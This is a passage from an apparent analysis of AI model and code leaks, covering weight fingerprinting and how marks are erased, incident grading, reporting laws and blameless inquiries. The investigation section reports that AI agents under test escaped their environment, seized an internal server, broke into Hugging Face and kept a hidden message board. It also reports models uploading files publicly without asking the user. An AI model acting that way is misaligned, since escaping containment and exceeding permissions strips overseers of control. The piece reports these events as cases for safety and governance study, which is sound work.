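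Freire argued that Anthropic probably still has some protection. Its engineers may have made creative choices when they selected, arranged and revised what Claude wrote, and copyright can protect those choices even if it doesn't protect the individual lines. This gives Anthropic a reasonable claim against anyone who copies all the code, because the copy includes the human contribution. Its claim against Claw-Code is more doubtful, because a rewrite may leave out the parts that humans wrote.

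The case for copyright in weights is weaker still. A programmer who edits AI-written code can point to the passages she changed, but nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model. A training program calculates them, mostly to make the model's predictions more accurate. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, and a court might treat weights as data. Opponents can also argue that weights are functional, like a machine's settings.

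On the other hand, a court could treat a model as a work shaped by human choices, because people choose its design, its training data and the length of its training, and then decide which of several versions to keep. Learning from publicly available text doesn't settle the question either way, since most text on the internet belongs to somebody and a new work can draw on older ones.

The LLaMA dispute could have tested whether copyright protects model weights, but Meta did not take it to court. It had good reasons not to, whatever its motive was. Winning would have removed a few copies of a model that was available elsewhere, while a ruling that weights have no copyright would have weakened every later claim Meta made. Authors were also suing Meta and other AI developers, which defended training on copyrighted works as fair use. Several commentators found it hypocritical that Meta relied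 on copyright to protect the resulting model.

Until a court decides whether copyright protects model weights, a developer can expect hosts to act on takedown notices, though someone may contest one. The developer also has a contract claim against people who accepted its license or a confidentiality agreement, even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. It has no such claim against a stranger who downloads them from a torrent without agreeing to any terms.

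### Miqu, and a developer that asked for credit

Around January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted files for a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them on 4chan. Neither said where the model came from.

Users soon suspected Mistral. The model's Hugging Face description listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some people thought Mistral had deliberately leaked the model for publicity, because it had released an earlier one with little more than a torrent link. Each clue had other possible explanations, since anybody can copy a prompt format or invent a suggestive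 name, but together they pointed quite strongly to Mistral.

On January 31, Arthur Mensch confirmed most of this on X. An employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as all its computers were available, so it could quickly start working with a few customers. It had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

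Mensch then suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding the model's removal. According to The Decoder, Mistral appeared to have no plans to have it taken down. Many users who replied to Mensch thanked him, and several asked for the full-precision weights as well. Others had already converted the leaked files back to a higher-precision format, which made them easier to modify but could not restore the detail lost in quantization.

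A takedown would have been an awkward choice for Mistral. Strangers had already made new versions, the model was old, and Mensch could use the attention to say that the company had made good progress since. Mistral would also have had to swear to its rights in weights it had derived from Meta's, when it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights at all. But without a takedown, Mistral's other early-access customers could see that a customer's employee had leaked a model without visible consequences, though Mistral may have dealt with that customer privately.

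Mensch did not claim that the watermark identified the customer responsible. Mistral does not appear to have published its marking method or stated whether each customer's copy had a different mark. If all the copies had the same mark, it could show that the model was Mistral's but not who had leaked it. Mistral might have learned who was responsible from the customer, or from the particular version that leaked.

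### How to mark a thousand copies of a model

Papers often use "watermark" for a mark that identifies the owner and "fingerprint" for one that identifies the recipient, though some use "fingerprint" for both. To identify recipients, a developer has to give each one a slightly different file.

Suppose a developer shares a model with 1,000 recipients and assigns each a random 32-bit code. For each of the 32 bits, the developer secretly picks 100 weights in different parts of the model. In each recipient's copy, it shifts those weights very slightly, up if the recipient's bit is 1 and down if it is 0. This changes 3,200 weights, less than one in two million even in the smallest LLaMA, so it should not noticeably affect the model's behavior.

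When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original at the secret positions. Each weight that has increased counts as a vote for 1, and each that has decreased counts as a vote for 0. The majority decides each bit, and the 32 bits form a code that the developer can look up in its list.

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) described an early method that does not need the original model for comparison. It stores the mark as a string of bits in the weights of one layer. For each bit, a term added to the training objective pushes a secret weighted sum of those weights above zero for a 1 or below zero for a 0. Anyone who knows how the sums are weighted can calculate them and read the mark. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, the mark survived further training and the deletion of 65% of the parameters.

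A developer needs to know how likely such a mark is to accuse the wrong person. If an unmarked file gives 32 random bits, it matches any particular recipient's code with probability 1/2^32. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that it matches somebody's is about

1,000 / 2^32 ≈ 2 in 10 million.

This assumes the developer requires an exact match. If it also accepts codes with up to three wrong bits, each recipient has 5,489 acceptable codes instead of one, and the chance of a false match rises to about 0.13%. That is uncomfortably high for an accusation that could end someone's career. Using 64-bit codes would reduce the chance to about 2 in a trillion, but the developer would have to mark twice as many weights.

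The other possible error is misreading the mark in a copy that really has one. Suppose that somebody has altered the leaked file so that each of the 100 stored copies of a bit has a 20% chance of being reversed, independently of the others. The developer expects 20 wrong votes and misreads the bit only if there are at least 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a count can stray from its average, gives

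probability of misreading a bit ≤ e^(−2 × 100 × (0.5 − 0.2)²) = e^(−18), or about 1.5 in 100 million.

The chance of misreading any of the 32 bits is at most 32 times the chance of misreading one, or about 5 in 10 million. Repetition works very well as long as damage to each copy is independent. If the developer had put all 100 copies in one layer, anyone who replaced that layer would remove them all, so the copies should be spread across many layers.

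### What damages a fingerprint

**Quantization** rounds the weights, which can erase a small change. Suppose the compressed format stores only values 0.01 apart and the developer moved each marked weight by 0.001. The change survives only if it pushed the weight across a rounding boundary, which happens about one time in ten. On average, 10 of the 100 copies of each bit remain readable, and the chance that none do is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. The developer has to round its original in the same way to see which weights differ. If it plans to distribute a quantized model, it can avoid this problem by marking the file after quantizing it.

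**Fine-tuning** is further training, usually on a small set of examples, and it moves many weights in directions unrelated to the code. If these movements are typically three times as large as the developer's change, the developer can learn very little from a single weight. But across all 100 weights, the developer's changes add up to 100 times the size of one, while the random movements partly cancel and add up to only about ten times their typical size. The total then has the correct sign more than 99.9% of the time. For the code to survive more intensive training, the developer would need more copies or larger changes.

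**Merging** averages the weights of two or more related models to combine their abilities. If only one of two models carries the mark, averaging halves each change the mark made to the weights, and the developer needs about four times as many copies to read it equally well. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, Ran and colleagues, 2024) found that the weight-based watermark it tested did not survive merging, but a fingerprint based on the model's answers did.

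Collusion is harder to defend against, because recipients can find marks by comparing their files. Two recipients with random 32-bit codes will differ on about 16 bits, so they can find about 1,600 marked weights and overwrite them with noise. They cannot find the marks for the other 16 bits, where their codes agree. The chance that any of the remaining 998 recipients has the same 16 bits is about 1.5%, so the developer can usually still identify both colluders. Five colluders would be much harder to identify, because all five would agree on only about 2 of the 32 bits, and about 250 innocent recipients would match those as well.

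Longer codes can solve this. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2008) constructs codes that can identify at least one member of a group of up to *c* colluders. Their length is about 100 × *c*² × ln(1/ε) bits, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For five colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, this gives about 35,000 bits. If each bit were stored in 100 weights, the code would occupy 3.5 million weights, or 0.05% of a model with 7 billion. Later researchers have found shorter codes, but the developer still has to decide in advance how many colluders to plan for.

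None of these marks helps if the leaked model runs on somebody else's server and the developer can only send it questions. For this situation, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. Testing a suspected service this way reveals the prompt to its operator, who can then block it, so the developer needs many prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 pairs of prompts and answers into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without making it less useful. Giving each recipient different pairs requires training each copy separately, which is much more work than adjusting a few thousand numbers.

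Even a fingerprint read without error shows only whose copy leaked. The recipient may have published it, but so might an intruder who stole it or a colleague who borrowed it with permission. The developer also had the marked file, so a recipient who denies responsibility can reasonably ask who on the developer's staff had access to it. A match is a good reason to question the recipient and examine their computer, but not to name them publicly.

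### When to remove a leak and when to claim it

Removal makes most sense when each additional copy does harm and only a few hosts have one. Personal data and working exploits are clear examples. Removing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities also makes sense, even if a torrent exists, because someone who would have clicked a download link may give up if they have to find the torrent and 200 gigabytes of free space. Delaying less determined users can give defenders time to fix their software. The developer should not count on delaying a criminal group or a government.

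Anthropic's decision to pursue the Claude Code copies was commercially defensible, since the product was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. The takedown could not keep the design from competitors, but it made the original files harder to find, according to PiunikaWeb, and gave Anthropic a record of its objection in case it later wanted to sue. PiunikaWeb also reported that suspicious npm packages appeared to be targeting developers who tried to compile the leaked code. Most of the embarrassment came from the removal of legitimate forks, which Anthropic could have avoided by sending a narrower notice.

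A developer risks less by acknowledging a leaked model as its own when the model is old, poses no unusual danger and has already spread too far to recall. The developer can then tell users what the model is, warn them about known faults and point them to a newer version. Acknowledging a leak does not give anyone permission to use the model, so a developer that wants to allow use has to publish terms, and one that doesn't should say so. Mistral could joke about its leak because it had already made its reputation by giving models away and no longer needed the leaked model. Anthropic could not have responded in the same way to a leak of Claude Mythos's weights.

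## Judging how serious a release was and whether to report it

The advice to remove a dangerous leak and acknowledge a harmless one assumes that the developer can tell whether a leak is dangerous. In the first days, the developer may know little more than that nobody seems to have been harmed, and people tend to find that too reassuring.

### How people misread a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. They asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led, in different versions of the story, to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck averted the failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful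 one, and clearly better than the one who failed.

In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of these, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information took the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley explained this by separating calculated risk from "felt" risk. The near misses made the danger feel smaller, although they gave participants little reason to change their estimate of the odds.

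Each harmless leak is some reason to feel safer, but a few of them are only weak evidence that harm is unlikely. Suppose that every leak has the same chance *h* of leading to serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that three leaks in a row are harmless is then (1 − *h*)^3. Even if *h* were 63%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so three harmless leaks rule out only values of *h* above 63% (at the usual 95% level). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless leaks. Leaks also differ, and the harmless ones so far involved models much weaker than Claude Mythos.

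The same researchers later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) limits the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes", which excludes disasters that somebody averted by a last-minute effort. Its scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. According to its abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2015) reprinted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions.

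The researchers call the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from an association of workplace health specialists, explains that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. Someone whose house survives a hurricane may conclude that it is sturdy. If he then notices that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a meter, he may decide to buy insurance. The Claude Code leak can also be read both ways. Anthropic could take comfort that the package contained no credentials or customer data, or worry that a build process that published one unintended file might have published a more damaging one.

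Other evidence broadly supports the finding but complicates it. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes further studies by the same three researchers, in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses with floods or hurricanes. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* reports that, in a test of 298 people recruited online, reactions depended partly on a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. Using independent data from casino roulette, Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012) found in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior* that after a number had almost won, some gamblers were more likely to bet on it and others less. This is only a weak objection, because almost winning a bet is different from almost suffering a disaster.

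Much of the supporting evidence comes from one small group of researchers, and none of these studies involved AI developers. In an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the researchers called for studies of groups, because they did not know which view prevails when some members have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones. A developer's incident team is such a group. Still, the experiments give good reason to grade a leak by what could have happened, using fixed questions so that the grade depends less on who assigns it.

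### Five questions for grading a release

A developer can grade a release low, medium or high on each of five questions:

1. What got out? Documents are low, source code or temporary use of a model is medium, and weights, or passwords that lead to them, are high.
2. Can the developer recall it? The grade is low if the developer can end all use within hours, medium if copies survive but go out of date, and high if they keep working indefinitely.
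3. How many copies did people make? A few copies whose holders the developer knows are low, a larger number that it can still count is medium, and public availability is high.
4. What could it do beyond models already public? The grade is low if outsiders gain little, medium if they gain something that could cause limited harm, and high if it could help somebody cause serious harm that public models could not.
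5. Did a safeguard or luck prevent harm? A safeguard that would work again is low, a mixture is medium, and luck is high.

| Question | LLaMA, 2023 | Sora, 2024 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What got out? | High: the weights, in all four sizes | Medium: use of an unreleased model, without its weights | Medium: readable source code, without weights or credentials |
| Can the developer recall it? | High: downloaded files keep working | Low: OpenAI ended access after about three hours, though visitors kept their clips | Medium: copies remain, but they become outdated as Anthropic changes the product |
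| How many copies? | High: a public torrent and probably thousands of downloads | Low: no copies of the model, and 217 clips | High: more than 40,000 forks |
| What could it do beyond public models? | Medium: users could alter it freely, but fraudsters already had ChatGPT | Medium: OpenAI was still worried about impersonation, but other video generators were available | Low: the product was already public, and the leak mainly revealed its design and defenses |
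| Safeguard or luck? | High: the approval process had failed, and Meta had no second barrier | Medium: OpenAI could revoke the tokens, but it knew about the leak because the artists announced it | High: no check stopped the file, which happened to contain nothing very dangerous |

Some of these grades are debatable. Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted a wave of phishing, might have graded LLaMA high on the fourth question, while Shawn Presser, who thought bad actors lacked the patience to use it, might have graded it low. In the Claude Code case, only Anthropic can find out whether it deliberately keeps credentials away from the folder it publishes. If it does, a safeguard was partly responsible for keeping them out of the release, and the last grade should be medium.

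The developer should treat a release as an emergency whenever the second and fourth grades are both high, because the release is then seriously dangerous and the developer cannot withdraw it. It should not average the grades. If a single criminal obtained the weights of a model that can write exploits, the low number of copies would bring down the average and make the event look less serious. The first and third grades help the developer decide what to do, such as whether to revoke passwords or trace a few known copies.

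The fifth grade is instead for deciding how thoroughly to investigate, even if the other grades are low. To assign it, the developer can ask whether whatever prevented harm this time would do so again if the next leak contained something worse. OpenAI could still revoke tokens, at least once it knew about the leak, but Anthropic was protected only by the harmless content of its source map, which a worse leak would not have.

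Two people should grade the release separately and then compare their answers, because people react differently to near misses. They should answer the first four questions before learning whether harm has occurred, so that a good outcome does not lower their grades. They should grade the release again when the facts change. LLaMA, for example, became much easier to misuse within days of the leak, once compressed versions ran on a single chip.

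### The same mistake with a model's weights

Suppose the packaging error of March 2026 had exposed the weights of a frontier model like Claude Mythos instead of Claude Code's source. The weights would hardly have fit in an npm package, but according to InfoQ and Axios, the source map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. That archive could plausibly have held the wrong files.

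Three grades would change:

- What got out rises from medium to high, because outsiders would have the model itself.
- Recall rises from medium to high. Anthropic can make leaked source code outdated by rewriting the product, but it cannot make a downloaded model forget how to find flaws.
- Ability beyond public models rises from low to high, if no public model can do the same.

The number of copies might start lower than it did for the code. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about two and a quarter hours to download at one gigabit per second. Few people have the equipment to run such a model. Anthropic might also be able to tell from its storage records who had downloaded it. But the grade would return to high as soon as one of those people shared the model by torrent.

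The fifth grade would stay high because Anthropic's conduct is the same in both versions. Somebody publishes a file by mistake and no check stops it. Leaking the code was embarrassing and leaking the weights would be an emergency, but the only difference is which file happened to be published. A developer that investigates only leaks of weights would be doing what the participants in the first experiment did when they gave the lucky manager a good rating.

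### Which releases a developer must report

The three American states with laws on frontier models generally would not require a developer to report the hypothetical leak immediately.

California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025). These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) added the same wording to the RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also contains this wording. Governor Pritzker signed that law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect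 on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, but developers that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days. "Self-exfiltration" means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

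| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must a loss of weights cause injury? | Do they name inadvertent release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 1, 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having reason to believe it occurred | Yes | No |
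| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | Unclear | Not in the reporting rule |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline does not cover newly leaked weights that somebody is about to misuse, because a loss of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured somebody.

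The state laws cover more than theft, but how much more is uncertain. When an approved researcher passes weights to a stranger, the stranger's access is fairly clearly unauthorized. The case is harder if the developer puts the weights on a public server, because the person who downloads them doesn't bypass any barrier. A regulator could argue that the developer never meant to authorize anyone, and the developer could respond that a public download link authorizes everyone. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, avoided this question by explicitly listing "inadvertent release", along with the unauthorized use of a frontier model and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

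The European code is also ambiguous about accidents. Its definition of insider threats includes "accidental model leakage", so signatories have to consider accidents when they protect their models. But the reporting rule mentions only exfiltration, a word that usually suggests someone took the weights deliberately. Under the code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over its own, and the Act defines a "serious incident" as one involving actual harm. A developer whose weights had leaked without hurting anyone could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, though this is not very convincing, because the five-day rule for exfiltration would then apply to almost nothing. Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and a cautious signatory would report the leak.

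If European reporting is required, the first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The American reports need only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

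### Whether the three cases would have qualified

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have had to report anything under these rules, even if all of them had been in force at the time.

LLaMA comes closest, because its weights got out. But the state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and by six. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

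6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations,

or about half a percent of the threshold. It is also well below the 10^25 operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models, but these still have to be critical safety incidents, and nobody has traced a death or injury to the LLaMA leak.

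The Sora protesters shared access to the model, but its weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. No one was injured, so none of the state definitions would apply. The European code might not have covered a video generator, and an artist's misuse of a token that OpenAI gave him would fit poorly in the category of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Claude Code leak contained no weights and resulted from a packaging mistake, whereas the European duty concerns incidents to which the developer's model contributed.

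The state laws also would not cover the reported use of Claude Mythos Preview by members of an online forum, because sending requests to a model does not give people access to its weights. The earlier New York bill might have covered the incident as unauthorized use of a frontier model, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The hypothetical leak would not be reportable at first either, which is more troubling. If Anthropic lost the weights of its most dangerous model, it would have no duty to report the loss in California, New York or Illinois until somebody was hurt, even if it learned of the loss within a day. Only the European code would probably call for a report within a week. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would close most of this gap because its clause on weights applies even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at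 tech pace*, the developer would have 72 hours to report.

A rule without a harm requirement can produce a very large number of reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* read another clause of the same bill, on loss of control, as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and noted that nobody can make a networked environment truly secure. The concern is fair for escapes from tests, which may be frequent. It is much weaker for a duty to report lost weights, because frontier developers should lose them very rarely. A regulator who hears of a loss only after an injury also can no longer warn anybody in time.

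The state laws do apply to such a leak indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties", which seems to include its own staff. If the developer does not follow its framework, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An accidental release could therefore break the law without being reportable, which gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about it. New York's new office can request additional reports that would help safety, and it could use this power to collect reports of near misses.

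The European AI Office's code already calls for some information about near misses. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, and a near miss can be a reason to update it. They must also mention any patterns, such as data on near misses, that may be connected with a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore learn about a harmless leak, though more slowly than through an incident report.

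A developer can report sooner than the law requires. In all three states, reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public records requests, but a developer that volunteers a report of something less serious should first ask whether the exemption covers it. Waiting for an injury would be hard to justify for a release with high grades on recall and ability, and the developer's own disclosure rules can require it to notify the authorities before one occurs.

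### The OECD's copyright incident

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, classed the Claude Code leak as an incident because of the harm to Anthropic's copyright. According to the machine-written explanation, the takedown and the removal of thousands of repositories "confirm the recognition of this harm". But they are weak evidence, because Anthropic soon withdrew its claim against nearly all of those repositories.

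A broad definition has some advantages. The monitor recorded the leak, so researchers can find and count it, while a regulator applying the American laws would have no record of it. Copyright infringement is also easier to establish than the risk that someone will use the code in an attack. And Anthropic suffered a real loss if competitors learned how its product works.

For safety purposes, though, copyright is the wrong reason to count the event. If courts decide that copyright does not cover model weights, a leak of weights that had not yet hurt anyone would involve no copyright harm, and it might rank lower in the monitor than the leak of a coding tool's source. The two Anthropic leaks of March 2026 also share one entry and one label, although a packaging script caused one and a website's default settings caused the other. Someone who searches the monitor for copyright harm will find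 the Claude Code leak next to disputes over training data, which are no help in learning about release checks.

The monitor could solve this by recording the harm that has occurred, and to whom, separately from the harm the same failure could have caused if it had released something else. It would then record the Claude Code leak as a commercial loss for Anthropic, but group its potential harm with that of a hypothetical leak of a frontier model's weights, because both involve the same missing check.

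## Investigating a release and publishing the findings

After closing and grading a leak, a developer still has to find out how it happened. The first explanation is usually that somebody made a mistake, which may be true. But people will go on making mistakes, so an inquiry has to explain why this one reached the public.

### What an inquiry has to establish

Investigators need to save the evidence before anyone repairs the system. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. A few days earlier, OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken over an internal package server. The staff took the server offline and preserved its storage, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that when staff later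 rebuilt the server, they also wiped a message board the agents had been using to exchange notes. If they had not saved the storage first, the repair could have destroyed much of the evidence.

After a packaging mistake, the evidence worth saving is the package, its build settings and logs, and any records of who downloaded it. After someone shares access, the record of requests is worth saving. Outsiders can rarely preserve any of this. The Decoder noted that even the sample clips on the Sora protesters' page soon disappeared.

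A full inquiry then has to answer six sets of questions:

1. **Timeline.** When did the mistake enter the process, when could outsiders first get the material, when did the developer find out, and when did it end the exposure?
2. **Detection.** Who noticed, and how? Had anyone in the company seen a sign earlier, and what did they do about it?
3. **Contributing causes.** What made the mistake likely, and why did nobody catch it?
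4. **Safeguards.** Which ones failed, which ones held, and where did the developer simply get lucky?
5. **Exposure.** What got out, who obtained it, and which records did the investigators check?
6. **Actions.** What will change, who is responsible for each change, and by what date?

Exact times allow a reader to separate two delays that need different remedies:

length of exposure = time until the developer found out + time it then took to end the exposure.

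Late discovery accounts for most of the Mythos Preview leak, whereas the response accounts for most of the Sora leak.

An event can also be discovered long after it happens. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January without asking the user. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case on May 25. If so, OpenAI discovered the first upload about seven months after it happened, a delay that readers can work out only if they have both dates.

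Companies often say they found "no evidence" of harm from an exposure. The value of that statement depends on where they looked. A company that keeps no download records will find no evidence of downloads even if there were some, so investigators should name the records they checked and the period those records covered.

### Looking for causes without looking for culprits

Google's engineers, whose chapter on blameless postmortems is the best-known guide to the method, decide in advance which kinds of event require a written postmortem. Anyone affected by another event can also request one. The people involved reconstruct what happened, and senior engineers check whether the draft covers the causes in enough depth and whether the planned actions address them. Google's published example includes a heading for where the team got lucky, which is particularly useful after a near miss.

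Interviewers get better answers if they ask what somebody saw and expected at each moment. Asking "What made the package look ready?" may reveal that the publishing screen shows a version number but no list of files, while "Why didn't you check the package?" invites an apology. Investigators' written findings are also more useful if they describe conditions the company can change, such as a build tool that generates source maps by default and the lack of a check to block packages containing them. If investigators write only that an engineer forgot to exclude a source map, the obvious remedy is to tell engineers to be careful.

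A blameless report can still describe bad decisions. OpenAI's technical report recounts that on June 27, more than a week before the server went down, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in a security test, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. The report gives the role of the people who decided, when they did so, and what information they had, but doesn't name anyone.

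The same report is less informative about an earlier warning. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or how much it mattered. OpenAI does not explain in its summary why the information failed to reach them, and it was still reviewing its process. Managers can avoid this kind of question by using blameless language such as "the significance was not apparent", which leaves out who failed to see it. An inquiry should establish who knew what at every level of the company, including the levels that commissioned it.

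An investigation can hold people accountable without blaming them. An engineer who explains a mistake in detail is accounting for it, and a manager who agrees to fix the cause by a certain date can be held to that promise. Some people object that nobody is accountable if nobody is to blame, but blaming the engineer instead would let the manager avoid responsibility for fixing the cause.

### When someone leaked on purpose

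The blameless method assumes that everyone was trying to keep the material private. This is not true when someone deliberately passes the material on, so a developer also needs the distinction a just culture makes between honest mistakes and reckless or deliberate violations.

An investigation should begin by asking whether the person who released the material meant to do so. If not, safety specialists often apply a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training would plausibly have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, the problem lies in the situation, and punishing the person would not fix it. If a colleague would have acted differently, the developer should ask whether the person knowingly took a serious risk without good reason or merely lacked training.

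The engineer behind the Claude Code leak appears to pass the substitution test easily, since Anthropic had published a source map by mistake once before. An engineer who switched off a release check to meet a deadline would be a harder case. If the whole team did so every week and its manager knew, a substitute would probably have done it too, even though it might look reckless.

The Sora artists deliberately shared their access and said so. They were not OpenAI employees, so the company's main sanction was to end that access. In the Miqu case, Mistral depended on its customer to discipline the customer's employee. Arthur Mensch charitably called that employee "over-enthusiastic" but gave no sign of having asked what the person knew about the rules. The contractor's worker in the Mythos case may have deliberately let friends in or may only have told them too much, and Anthropic has published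 nothing that would settle which.

Even when a leak was clearly deliberate, the developer needs an ordinary inquiry into its own systems. Expelling an artist does not explain why one tester's token could give anyone on the internet access. Different staff should handle discipline and the systems inquiry, because people will tell investigators very little if they expect their answers to be used in a disciplinary hearing.

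A developer can also give people a way to report concerns, both as an alternative to leaking and for those who witness a leak. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff who are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct to report it anyway, and it lists retaliation as a form of misconduct. Under the policy, however, contractors should first tell their own employer, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. This could work badly for a leak like that of Mythos Preview, because the first person to notice might work for the contractor, whose managers have the most to lose from telling the developer. It would be safer to let contractors report any suspected model leak directly to the developer.

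### What the four companies published

None of the six releases compared here led to a published inquiry. The table compares what each company disclosed with the checklist. "None found" in the last column means that no later public findings turned up, though the company may have investigated privately.

| Release | Timeline | Detection | Causes | Safeguards | Exposure | Actions | Later findings |
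|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | No | No | Some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" | Defended its release strategy in general terms | Would not say whether the files were genuine | Takedown notices | None found |
| Miqu (Mistral) | When training ended, but not when the leak occurred | No | An employee of an early-access customer | A watermark, but not whether it identified the customer | An old, quantized model | Suggested that the poster credit Mistral | None found |
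| Sora (OpenAI) | No | No | No; rejected the artists' accusations | No | No | Paused access while it looked into the matter | None found |
| Claude Code source, 2026 (Anthropic) | No | No | A packaging error; a manual step done wrongly | Denied that anyone had bypassed them | No sensitive customer data or credentials; no count of downloads | Withdrew the version; announced improvements | None found |
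| Mythos drafts (Anthropic) | No | No; *Fortune* reported having alerted it | Human error in configuring the website's software | No | No customer data or core infrastructure | Closed public access | None found |
| Mythos Preview access (Anthropic) | No | Was investigating "a report" | Access through a vendor's environment, but not how | No evidence of spread beyond that environment | No evidence of effects on core systems; nothing on what the users did | Announced an investigation | None found |

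The companies said the most about causes and exposure, usually in a phrase that made the event sound smaller. They said almost nothing about timing or detection, though disclosing either would not normally reveal a trade secret. None publicly named a person or team responsible for a correction or gave a date for finishing it.

Meta told CyberScoop that people had "tried" to get around the approval process, although somebody had plainly succeeded. Mensch's short post about Miqu was much more direct. It was far from an inquiry, but readers learned more from it than from Meta's defense of its strategy.

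Outsiders, including Shawn Presser, Tibor Blaho and several journalists, established most of what the public knows about these cases. This is a haphazard way to investigate because it depends on what outsiders can access. Anyone could download and study the Claude Code package, but nobody outside Anthropic and its vendor can examine the records of the Mythos accounts.

### Boris Cherny's explanation

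In its official statement, Anthropic attributed the Claude Code leak to human error. Boris Cherny, an engineer on the product, explained in public posts that the deployment process included a manual step that the team had not done correctly. He added that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and that nobody had been fired.

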